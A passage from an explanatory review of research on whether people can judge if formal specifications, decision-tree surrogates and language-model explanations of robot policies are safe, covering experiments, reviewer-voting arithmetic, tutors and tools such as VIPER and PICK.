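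Other experiments have found that wording matters. Czepa and Zdun ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, and found specification patterns easier to understand than linear temporal logic (LTL). A specification pattern is a named template for a common kind of requirement, for example that one event must always follow another. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language* that people understood the commonly used patterns well, but warn that engineers can't assume the intuitive meaning matches the formal one. These findings are compatible with Siu's. A good template can help a nurse understand what a rule requires, but she must still work out everything the rule permits in a particular corridor, and clearer wording may help much less with that.

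The null result for complexity deserves less weight because all the specifications were short and participants made slightly more errors on the more complex ones. Siu and colleagues think other factors may have hidden a real effect.

### Experts were equally sure when they were wrong

Across all 62 participants, average confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Siu and colleagues call this difference operationally negligible.

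Thirteen participants had rated their familiarity with formal methods as 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right. With only thirteen experts, the experiment could easily have missed a similarly small difference among them, so experts may still have some sense of when they are wrong. But the difference would have to be large to be useful to a hospital, and nothing in the results suggests a large one.

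The experts were also no more suspicious than the novices. They gave each of the three answers about as often, with no statistically significant difference. A hospital that asks a logician to approve a specification may therefore get a somewhat better judgement, but it may learn almost nothing from the logician's confidence about whether that judgement is right.

Siu and colleagues partly defend the experts by pointing out that people who work in formal methods mostly write specifications, or build software that uses them, and seldom check by hand what a specification would let a robot do. Knowing how to construct rules may be less useful for this kind of checking than knowing how people get round them.

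### How often researchers had tested the claim

Siu and colleagues also looked at how other researchers had supported the claim that formal specifications are readable. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 references they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications.

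Of the 25 papers reviewed, three cited some social science in support of their approach, but none built findings from research about people into its method. In all 25 cases, nobody apart from the paper's own authors had tried to interpret the specifications that the method produced.

The audit relied on a single search of one database, so it will have missed some papers, and it covers only those that claim readability. Several researchers had already studied how people read formal notation, some of them decades earlier, but all the experiments that Siu and colleagues found used people with at least some training in formal methods.

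### What trained readers get wrong

The earliest of these experiments used Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 staff, students and computing professionals, who had used Z for 4.6 years on average. One of their four experiments concerned if-then rules. In a typical question, participants were told that if a reactor's coolant is above its maximum temperature, the reactor's status is not OK. They were also told that the status was not OK, and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status may have another cause, but people may be tempted to answer that the coolant is too hot.

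Participants answered 90 per cent of such questions correctly when the rules described realistic systems, and 79 per cent when they described coloured shapes. In the other three experiments, the abstract versions were often easier, so realistic content does not always help. More experienced users of Z made fewer errors. Vinter and colleagues also found that many people made the same mistakes, and point out that a team reviewing a specification together might therefore miss them.

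The form of a rule can greatly affect how well people reason from it, even when its meaning stays the same. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and applied it to a missile system with the rule "if the position is not the target, report a miss". If the system reports a hit, the position must be the target. The model predicted that an expert would have a 4.4 per cent chance of failing to draw that conclusion. When the rule was reversed to "if the report is a hit, the position is the target", the predicted chance of failure was 0.5 per cent for an expert and 2.9 per cent for a novice. The model explains only 18 per cent of the variation in the answers, but its predictions suggest that writing each rule in the direction in which its reader will use it is an easy improvement.

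In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students who were about two months into a university course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of the questions about symbols and 79 per cent of those about if-then rules, but only 66 per cent when one rule was nested inside another. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that modest training is enough to understand specifications and that the earlier findings of Vinter's group "do not necessarily hold". Siu and colleagues object that the students were in the middle of a course on the subject, and that they did best at recognising symbols, which requires little reasoning.

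The students did worst on incomplete operations in Z, with 63 per cent correct. An operation is incomplete if its description omits some situations or quantities. In Z, a quantity that the description omits may take any value, whereas in most programming languages a quantity that an instruction does not mention stays the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that the students read the specifications as if they were programs and so assumed that whatever was left out would not change. They advise specification writers to state what an operation does in every situation.

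Some people make the same assumption when they write formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in explaining the logic and nobody in the audience noticed. Over two years, they questioned three groups of students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had come across LTL before. Some students who had to translate English sentences into formulas assumed that a light on a panel, or a door on a locomotive, would stay as it was unless the formula changed it.

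The participants made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. In the later rounds, students got 23 and 24 per cent of the translations from LTL into English wrong, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. When they translated English into LTL, the students got 47 per cent wrong in both rounds and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. But a stakeholder reviewing an expert's formula has to do more than translate it accurately. "Reach the goal within 30 steps, and stay clear of the opponent for the first 20" is a perfect translation of the formula with the two paths, and a reviewer could produce that sentence without noticing the loophole.

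One translation error shows how people can miss such a loophole. The formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks for ever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, which restricts the light only when it is on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

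In all three cases, people filled a gap in the rule by assuming ordinary behaviour. They expected unmentioned quantities to stay the same and a light with a blinking rule to blink, just as a reader of the two-path formula may expect the robot to keep its distance after step 20. A formula permits everything it doesn't forbid, so a reviewer who fills its gaps with common sense will approve more behaviour than she realises. This is an inference across different notations and tasks, and no experiment has measured how much of the affirmation bias this gap-filling explains.

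Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of Greenman's data to look for the bias directly. In that part, participants saw a formula and one sequence of states, and had to say whether the sequence satisfied the formula. They did much better than the capture-the-flag players, as one would expect, since they were trained and had only one sequence to check and two possible answers. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every round when the sequence satisfied the formula, but one round showed no significant difference when it didn't. Siu and colleagues see a parallel with their own result, but it is fairly weak, because a difference can fail to reach significance just because a group is small, and one of the rounds had only eleven students.

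Later work has also found people without training who handle temporal logic well. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets users ask about a simulated driver's behaviour by building queries, which the software treats as logical formulas. Participants with no background in logic were good at forming and interpreting queries, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and some ignored the constraints a query placed on the driver's behaviour. The task is much easier than validation, because a person who asks to see an overtaking manoeuvre only needs to recognise one. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the study of misconceptions to a version of the logic for runs that end, as a robot's runs do.

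### Objections to the experiment

Siu and colleagues accept that the capture-the-flag grid game differs from a hospital, and they do not offer 45 per cent as an estimate of how real reviewers would perform. They name two differences that could matter. Real reviewers usually have some idea of how often a supplier's specifications are sound, which the participants lacked. Real reviewers also face consequences for mistakes, whereas the participants earned money for right answers and lost nothing for wrong ones. People generally dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the threat of a penalty might make reviewers more careful. The effect of experience with a supplier is harder to predict, though a nurse who has seen twenty good specifications in a row may well read the next one less critically.

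Another objection is that most of the participants were novices, who shouldn't be expected to check formal logic. Siu and colleagues reply that most people who use robots will be novices too. If readability helps only people with years of practice in logic, it is of little use to a cleaner or a patient. They also describe Vinter's *Evaluating formal specifications* (1998) as showing that years of experience predict accurate interpretation better than the type of training does, and that short courses help people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. If this is right, a hospital could not fix the problem by sending its staff on a two-day course.

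Unfamiliar symbols can't account for most of the errors, though they probably made the work more tiring. STL was new to most participants and several complained about the symbols, but people did no better with the text format, which had none. Scores also varied widely among the participants who already knew formal methods, who had less reason to struggle with the notation.

A defender of formal methods could also say that the experiment gave people a task better suited to software. In a small game, software can search every plan that a specification permits, without stopping at the first one that wins. This is a good reason to use formal specifications for verification, but validation still needs people because software can check only against wishes that somebody has written down.

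Siu and colleagues ask their field to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently readable, though Siu told MIT News that specifications are still worth developing as a way to explain what a system does. The group proposes showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, which would keep them from simply approving whatever they are shown. It also proposes studying how auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers learn to look for ways of breaking the rules, since training in formal methods includes little practice at this. The 2023 experiment did not test either proposal.

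## Does practice, feedback or a second reviewer improve the judgement?

In a 2024 experiment by Hurley and colleagues, whose group included Siu, making people work through examples of what a specification permits did not significantly improve their judgement of specifications. The exercise seemed promising because a reviewer who has to produce examples can't approve a specification after a quick glance. The idea came from teaching, where active learning means that students do something with the material, such as writing or discussing, and think about what they are doing. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 225 studies of science and engineering courses, which found that active learning raised students' performance and lowered failure rates.

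### Drawing paths before answering

The experiment had 55 adult participants, most of them volunteers from the general public, who earned $15 for finishing and $2 for each right answer. The game had the same rules as the earlier example with two paths. Each participant judged ten specifications, each with its own starting map, as "valid" if every permitted path would win and "invalid" otherwise.

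The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols and used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of logical signs. They described positions only by grid coordinates, so a rule might require the robot to stay left of column 4 from time 0 to time 12. The researchers avoided rules about the distance to the opponent because these would have made the task trivial. This makes the test harder than checking a well-written rule for a hospital ward, where an engineer can require a distance from people. It is a fairer test of rules that software learns from recordings, which may contain only coordinates and times.

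Participants worked under one of three conditions:

- **No drawing.** The control group read the specification and answered. They had scratch paper, but the screen gave them no way to draw a path.
- **Drawing without a check.** To answer "valid", participants had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one path that satisfied it and lost. Nobody told them whether their paths really satisfied the specification.
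- **Drawing with a check.** Participants had the same task, but a runtime monitor, a program that compares a finished path with the specification, rejected any path that broke the rules and gave a hint. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess. The researchers scored these guesses as wrong.

| Group | Participants | Gave up on the task | Accuracy of the rest | Average time of the rest |
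|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without a check | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with a check | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud as they drew paths without a check, because the researchers analysed them separately. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each group did significantly better than chance, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent but had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

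Practice within the session did not noticeably help either, since participants were no more likely to be right on later questions than on earlier ones. Confidence remained a poor guide, because no group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident overall, and this link was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. Hurley and colleagues conclude that accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent would be unacceptable for most real uses of automation.

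### How firm is the result?

One of the printed statistics contains an error. The researchers compared the groups with an F statistic, which measures the differences between group averages relative to the spread within groups. They report F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, where p is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the conditions had no effect. But an F of 0.0804 would give a p of about 0.92, and a p of 0.453 would require an F of about 0.80. A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation, although a rough recalculation from the printed averages and standard deviations gives an F nearer 0.4. The differences between groups are far from significant under any of these values.

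The participant counts don't quite match either. The three groups had 51 members, and four more people thought aloud, for a total of 55. Removing the eight who gave up from the 51 leaves 43, but the 42 in F(2, 42) implies that the analysis included 45. Two extra people would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

The small size of the groups is a more serious limitation. With 13 people left in the control group and 15 in the group with the check, the difference of five percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a gain of 16 points would have left the control group judging only 78 per cent of the specifications correctly.

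Excluding the people who gave up may also hide a benefit of checked drawing, which may keep reviewers from giving up. There is weak evidence for this, as one in 16 gave up with checked drawing and four in 17 without it. The researchers identified these people afterwards, mainly by how little time they had spent. Scoring guesses as wrong may also have lowered the checked group's score, but by at most five percentage points, because only eight of its 160 answers were guesses.

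The check did seem to make the work more bearable. Fourteen participants complained of confusion or frustration, with words such as "overwhelming" and "mind boggling". Eight of them had drawn paths without a check, five were in the control group, and only one had drawn paths with a check. A hospital that asks its staff to draw paths should therefore include the check, if only to keep them willing to do the work.

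### Why drawing did not help

Many participants misread the rules. In the group whose paths were not checked by software, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification. Participants had been told to draw only paths that satisfied it, and this was always possible. Some paths missed a time limit by one step, others ignored part of the specification, and a few were too short to be meaningful. In the other group, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths (21 per cent), and participants had to try again. If misreading had been the main problem, these corrections should have raised accuracy considerably.

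The unchecked paths help explain why they didn't. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were significantly more likely to have drawn compliant paths than people who rightly rejected it. Someone who draws three compliant winning paths understands the rules well enough to follow them, but has looked only at ways of winning. Some of those who rightly rejected a specification had drawn a losing path that broke the rules, so they gave the right answer without finding the loophole.

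In the earlier two-path example, the rule about keeping clear of the opponent ends at step 20. A reviewer could draw the safe path along row 1, then the same path after waiting one step, and again after waiting two. All three comply and win. None goes near the opponent after step 20, so the reviewer takes three correct drawings as evidence for a faulty specification and approves it.

Three compliant winning paths are weak evidence that every permitted path wins. If one in ten permitted paths loses, three picked at random would still all win 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). Reviewers who are trying to draw winning paths are even less likely to find a losing one. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed. The instructions may have contributed, because anyone inclined to answer "valid" had to look only for wins.

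The check should prevent reviewers from rejecting a valid specification, because to reject one they must draw a path that complies with it and still loses, and no such path exists. It doesn't prevent them from accepting an invalid specification, which is the more dangerous mistake. The groups' accuracy figures combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't show how many invalid specifications each group caught.

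A few participants found a better approach. One "imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged", and checked whether the rules would stop it. In the two-path example, this robot would wait until the distance rule expired and then walk up to the opponent. If the rules prevent the robot from getting caught, the reviewer should then ask whether it can miss the goal, for example by standing still for 30 steps. Asking whether it can reach the goal would repeat the original mistake. Hurley and colleagues don't report whether this participant scored better than others.

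They propose training people to look for cases that meet the requirements but violate the intent, and having software generate such cases. A simple change to the experiment would require people to make an honest attempt to find such a case before answering "valid". The nurse checking the rules for a tray delivery would have to spend five minutes looking for a way the robot could disturb somebody without breaking the rules. The 2024 experiment did not test this change.

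### Why 65 per cent does not mean progress since 2023

Accuracy was 45 per cent in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment of Siu and colleagues and 65 per cent in 2024, but this doesn't mean that reviewers had improved. Participants in 2023 chose among three answers, so random guessing would have scored 33 per cent that year and 50 per cent in 2024. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 18 per cent of the answers in 2023 and 30 per cent in 2024. This adjusted comparison is still rough, because the 2023 participants clearly favoured one answer.

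The tasks also differed. The 2024 specifications were longer, the game was simpler than capture the flag, and the researchers left out people who had given up. Drawing can't explain the higher score, because the control group drew nothing on screen and still got 62 per cent.

### Asking several reviewers

A hospital could ask several people to judge each specification and go with the majority. Participants in both experiments worked alone, so the likely effect has to come from arithmetic. If each reviewer is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

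p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

where the first term covers the case in which all three are right and the second the case in which exactly two are. For p = 0.65, this gives 0.275 + 0.444, or about 72 per cent. Five reviewers would reach 76 per cent, and it would take seventeen to reach 90 per cent.

When individual reviewers are right less than half the time, a majority vote is right even less often. Participants answered the hardest question in the 2024 experiment correctly only 32 per cent of the time, and at that rate a majority of three would be right 24 per cent of the time. It is unclear why the question was so hard. Its specification contained a negation, but people judged other specifications with negations about as well as the rest. In 2023, participants recognised fewer than about 40 per cent of the invalid specifications. If three reviewers each caught 40 per cent, a majority of them would catch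 35 per cent.

Voting can therefore make judgements worse on some specifications even when reviewers are right 65 per cent of the time on average. Suppose reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time on half of the specifications and 40 per cent of the time on the other half. A majority vote of three would be right 97 per cent of the time on the easy half and 35 per cent on the hard half. By paying for two more reviewers, the hospital would raise the overall average by one percentage point, to 66 per cent.

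Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Vinter's group found that many people made the same errors with formal notation, and affirmation bias makes every reviewer more likely to approve. If three reviewers effectively give one shared answer in half of the cases, because they make the same assumption or two of them defer to the third, the majority's accuracy falls from 72 to 68 per cent.

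A second reviewer is more useful for revealing doubt. Two independent reviewers who are each right 65 per cent of the time will agree on about 55 per cent of the specifications, and will be right on 78 per cent of those. The hospital can re-examine every specification on which they disagree. Shared bias weakens this check too, because two reviewers who miss the same loophole will agree.

For safety, the hospital could also let any one reviewer block approval. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 60 per cent of bad specifications and accept 90 per cent of good ones. A majority vote would catch 65 per cent of the bad ones and accept 97 per cent of the good ones. If one objection were enough to reject a specification, the three would catch 94 per cent of the bad ones but accept only 73 per cent of the good ones.

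The hospital can reduce these false alarms by asking the objector for an example. Software can check whether the example satisfies the specification, and someone responsible for the ward can decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. If only one of three reviewers finds the path past the sleeping neighbour, the fault is still there even though the other two approved the rules, and a majority vote would overrule the person who found it.

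### Tutors for temporal logic

Software can give reviewers much more practice than a single session allows. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor based on mistakes that Greenman and colleagues had catalogued. Learners either choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner has misunderstood.

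In one question, the learner has to choose the formula that means "whenever the engine is running, the headlight is on then or comes on later". The right answer is G(engine → F headlight), where G means "always", F means "now or later" and the arrow means "if … then". One wrong option leaves out the G, so the rule applies only at the first moment. Someone who picks it probably assumes that a rule keeps applying without an "always". The tutor shows a sequence of events that exposes the mistake. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception in general terms, and it chooses later questions to target it.

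By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The most common misconception, behind 29 per cent of the wrong answers, was assuming an "always" that the formula didn't contain. Other misreadings that made a formula stricter than it was accounted for another 24 per cent. These percentages depend partly on which questions the tutor selected, but they fit the earlier evidence that people assume sensible behaviour where a rule doesn't specify any.

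The tutor probably teaches something useful, but its developers report no controlled test of how much people learn from it. On average, users had answered only about nine questions. At an error rate of 23 per cent, it takes about 21 questions to make five mistakes, so a typical user may never have reached the general explanations. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, models whether learners answer more accurately as they complete more questions, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. The model covers only people who use the tutor, so it can't show how they would have done with another kind of practice.

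Success with the tutor also doesn't guarantee success at validation. The participants who drew three compliant winning paths could follow a specification, but they still missed the losing paths it permitted.

### Changing the task instead of training the reviewer

Some of the same researchers have had better results from asking people easier questions. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, which, much like ARTEMIS, has the user judge concrete examples on which several candidate formulas disagree. But PICK drops a candidate only after two answers count against it, so one mistaken answer doesn't eliminate the right formula.

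The researchers tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns for recognising text such as dates, with 50 people in each condition. People who chose directly from a list of four patterns were right 22 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the problem, while those who used PICK to judge examples were right 58 to 84 per cent of the time. PICK's advantage was clear on two of the four problems, significant on a third only when PICK hid the list of patterns, and not significant on the fourth. In one problem, none of the patterns was right. Only 26 per cent of the people who chose from the list recognised this, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who used PICK.

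These results cast some doubt on the proposal by Siu and colleagues to show reviewers several specifications and ask which is valid. People who compared regular expressions in a similar way did poorly, though they might have done even worse with only one expression to approve or reject.

Prasad and colleagues report that, for linear temporal logic, novices using PICK matched people with some training in the field. In their talk, they say a typical novice needed between 8 and 13 judgements to choose among three to nine candidates. That is a reasonable amount of work for a nurse, although a robot's run through a busy ward takes longer to judge than a short sequence of lights switching on and off. The method also depends on the candidates. If none of them covers a loud chime at night, the examples that distinguish between them may never include one.

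### Forcing reviewers to think

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision aid so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by giving their own answer first. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI advice, although participants disliked them. Requiring people to draw paths is similar, because they have to spend time on a specification before they judge it.

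But the reviewers in the 2024 experiment received no advice that they could trust too much. Hospital staff usually will receive such advice, because the supplier will have told them that the robot is safe. So the 2024 result doesn't show that forcing is useless in a real review, but it does show that extra effort is not enough if people use it to look for examples that work.

### Longer courses and professional rule-breakers

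The 2024 participants learned the notation and took the test in one session. Hurley and colleagues note that single-session experiments on active learning have had mixed results, while much of the work that found strong effects lasted a semester or more. They recommend studies over several sessions. They also think people with less experience in science may have benefited from drawing, but the control group had too few of them to test this. A semester of logic is too much to ask of a nurse or a cleaner but might be reasonable for a regulator's staff, who would review specifications every week.

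Another option is to recruit people whose jobs already involve looking for loopholes. Hurley and colleagues suggest comparing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants with lay people and with experts in formal methods. They did not test these professionals, and the skill may not carry over. A forensic accountant finds suspicious transactions partly because she knows what ordinary accounts look like, but she doesn't have the same knowledge of what is ordinary in a hospital corridor.

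Hurley and colleagues also think that people who know the task would have been more useful participants than the general public. A hospital could pair an auditor with a nurse. The auditor might notice that the distance rule ends when the robot delivers the tray, and the nurse would know that another patient sleeps beside the way out.

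## Does a simpler description of the policy help people find its faults?

A reviewer can read a description that software derives from the policy itself, such as a chart of its decisions or an explanation in words. In experiments, these descriptions have often helped people predict a robot's next action or work out why it failed. Few experiments have tested whether they help people notice that a policy is bad, so that is much less clear.

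Papers on explanation often fail to separate whether people like the explanation, whether they can predict what the robot will do next, and whether they can tell a bad policy from a good one. A nurse may like an explanation that taught her nothing. She may also predict correctly that the robot will turn left at the lift without realising that the turn takes it from an isolation room into a surgical ward.

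### Turning a network into a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers train to imitate a policy so that people or software can examine it. Decision trees are a common choice. A tree for a robot vacuum might first check whether the floor ahead drops by more than three centimetres. If it does, the vacuum reverses. If not, the tree checks whether the battery is below 15 per cent, and so on until it reaches an action.

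Much later work builds on VIPER, a method for extracting such trees that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER needs the trained network and an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the same estimate for the network's own choice of action. The method works as follows:

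1. Run the network several times and record each situation it meets, with the action it chooses.
2. Give each recorded situation the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the reward that the worst possible action would lose.
3. Draw a training set from the records in proportion to these weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Run the tree in place of the network. Record the situations it reaches, label each with the action the network would have taken, and add them to the records.
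5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because the tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that never occurred in the network's own runs. If the tree steers the vacuum too close to a table leg, it needs examples of how to get away, which those runs may not contain.

The weights make the tree most accurate where a wrong action does the most harm. Suppose that on open floor the network's best action is worth 100 and its worst is worth 98, while at the top of the stairs they are worth 100 and −400. The weights are then 2 and 500, so VIPER samples the stair situation 250 times as often. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score, where a node is either a question or a final action. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

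The weights also show why fidelity, the closeness of a surrogate to the original policy, is hard to express as one percentage. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single situation and receives no reward, while another differs in almost every situation and receives nearly the maximum. So if a supplier says that a tree agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time, a hospital learns little unless it also knows in which situations the two disagree.

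Some policies don't fit into a small tree. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 per cent less than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree performs poorly whenever a tree can't approximate the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. The Pong tree also worked from numbers such as the ball's position and speed, not from the picture on the screen. A robot that relies on cameras would need another program to extract such numbers, and that program can make mistakes.

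### What a proof about the tree covers

Software can check a decision tree far more easily than a neural network because a tree consists of simple comparisons. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the numbers describing a Pong scene could shift before the chosen action changed. The software took under three seconds per scene for their tree. It took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for a network in four scenes, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

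They also tried to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball bouncing between walls. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in test runs. But the software found a case where the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers fixed the fault by adding one question at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. After either change, the software proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, given the game's simplified physics and a minimum ball speed.

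The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. A proof about the tree would apply to the network only if both chose the same action in every situation, and the counterexample shows that they didn't. So the proof covers the robot only if the robot runs the tree. If the supplier installs the network and provides the tree as a description, the robot may have faults that the tree lacks. A hospital that receives such a proof should ask whether the robot runs the tree or the network.

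Even when the tree is installed, the proof covers only the stated property, under an assumed model of the world. For a cart balancing a pole, the researchers proved that the pole would stay up for the first ten time steps, using simplified equations of motion. Somebody must also think of the property to prove. No single sentence covers most of what people want from a robot on a hospital ward, as "never miss the ball" does for a Pong player.

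### How simple is simple enough to read?

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees that software could verify, and they didn't test whether people could read them. A tree with 31 nodes fits on a page. At ten seconds a node, the 769-node Pong tree would take more than two hours to read, and the tree for the running robot would take 27 hours. Checking one decision is much quicker, because the reader needs only the questions on one branch.

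Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose measures of both kinds of effort in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as a plain Python program with the arithmetic written out line by line, because one short command can hide many operations.

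The researchers applied these measures to about 40,000 simplified policies trained to imitate networks on tasks ranging from balancing a pole to Atari games. The policies included decision trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by computing time, but a small network could be simpler than a comparable tree when measured by size. The type of policy with the best balance of simplicity and performance varied by task. It was a small network in a lunar-landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the simplified policies solved the game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each situation, and a busy hospital corridor would probably take more numbers to describe.

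No people took part in this evaluation. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures give similar conclusions to earlier user studies, but the measures cover only the effort of reading, and a reader can follow every line and still miss a fault. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people did no better with short decision trees than with formulas. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people can explain and edit the tree programs its method produces. Once someone has found a fault, editing would let a developer repair it directly, as Bastani and colleagues did in the simplified Pong game.

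### Liking an explanation

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) notes that a considerable part of the literature evaluated explanations by measuring people's satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. A 2023 review by Kandul and colleagues, cited by Hurley and colleagues, showed how far reported satisfaction can differ from performance.

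An experiment on pensions shows the same gap under controlled conditions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, one group saw only the right answers. Another also received explanations based on the calculation behind each answer. The last group received "placebic" explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained no new information.

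People given useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than people given empty ones, yet participants rated the two kinds as equally satisfying. People given empty explanations did no better than people given none. The benefit of useful explanations over none is less certain, because people given useful ones earned significantly larger bonuses but did not make significantly smaller errors (p = 0.07).

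A supplier's survey showing that operators are happy with a robot's explanations is therefore weak evidence that they understand the robot. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. So a hospital could ask staff to predict several of the robot's actions before asking whether they feel they understand it.

### Predicting the next action

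A language model can turn a surrogate tree into ordinary sentences, which should suit a nurse better than a chart. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They first train a tree to imitate the policy. For a given situation, software follows the tree to its chosen action and lists the conditions along that branch. The language model then writes an explanation from this list, a description of the task and a few examples. If the robot can see rubble but the conditions concern only which rooms are unexplored, the model can infer that the robot is exploring and leaving the rubble for later.

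In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 29 people predicted a robot's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none. An increase of that size would raise accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. The tree-based explanations did about as well as those written by a human expert. The odds with them were 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the robot's behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the bare list of conditions.

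Taken at face value, these ratios imply that people predicted worse with the behaviour-based explanations or the bare list than with no explanation, though the paper had no hypotheses about those comparisons.

Participants' preferences didn't match their performance. They predicted much better with tree-based explanations than with behaviour-based ones, but showed no significant preference for them. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although the expert's didn't help them predict any better. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the robot's strategy because those explanations could have been true of another robot.

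Participants also failed to recognise hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. When asked to mark any false or illogical statement, they made marks that had no significant relation to the real errors. Errors in the explanations did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, but this is only mildly reassuring because an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a moderate effect. An error that does not affect people's predictions of the next move can still be dangerous when they decide whether to approve the robot. For example, a nurse who is wrongly told that the robot checks for patients before turning may still predict the turn correctly, but she will expect the robot to stop when a patient is there.

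Some of the language model's mistakes resemble the ones people make with formulas. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, situations in which a robot's action fitted both exploring and rescuing. When the robot was exploring and the model was given only examples of its behaviour, it identified the strategy in none of 20 cases, because it interpreted the robot's actions as attempts to rescue people. With the tree's conditions, it was right in 90 per cent of cases. A fluent explanation may therefore describe what a sensible robot would be doing, and a reviewer needs to check whether this robot is doing it.

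The conditions from the tree reduce this problem, but the tree only imitates the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the policy's actual decision process, and that their trees can't take camera images as input.

Better understanding doesn't always lead to better work. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of a robot teammate in Minecraft. They showed 48 people recordings of play with no explanation, with a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or with its decision trees on screen. Every two minutes they paused to ask what was happening, what the robot based its decisions on and what it would do next. The explanations helped people with understanding and prediction, the higher levels of situation awareness, but not with perceiving what was happening.

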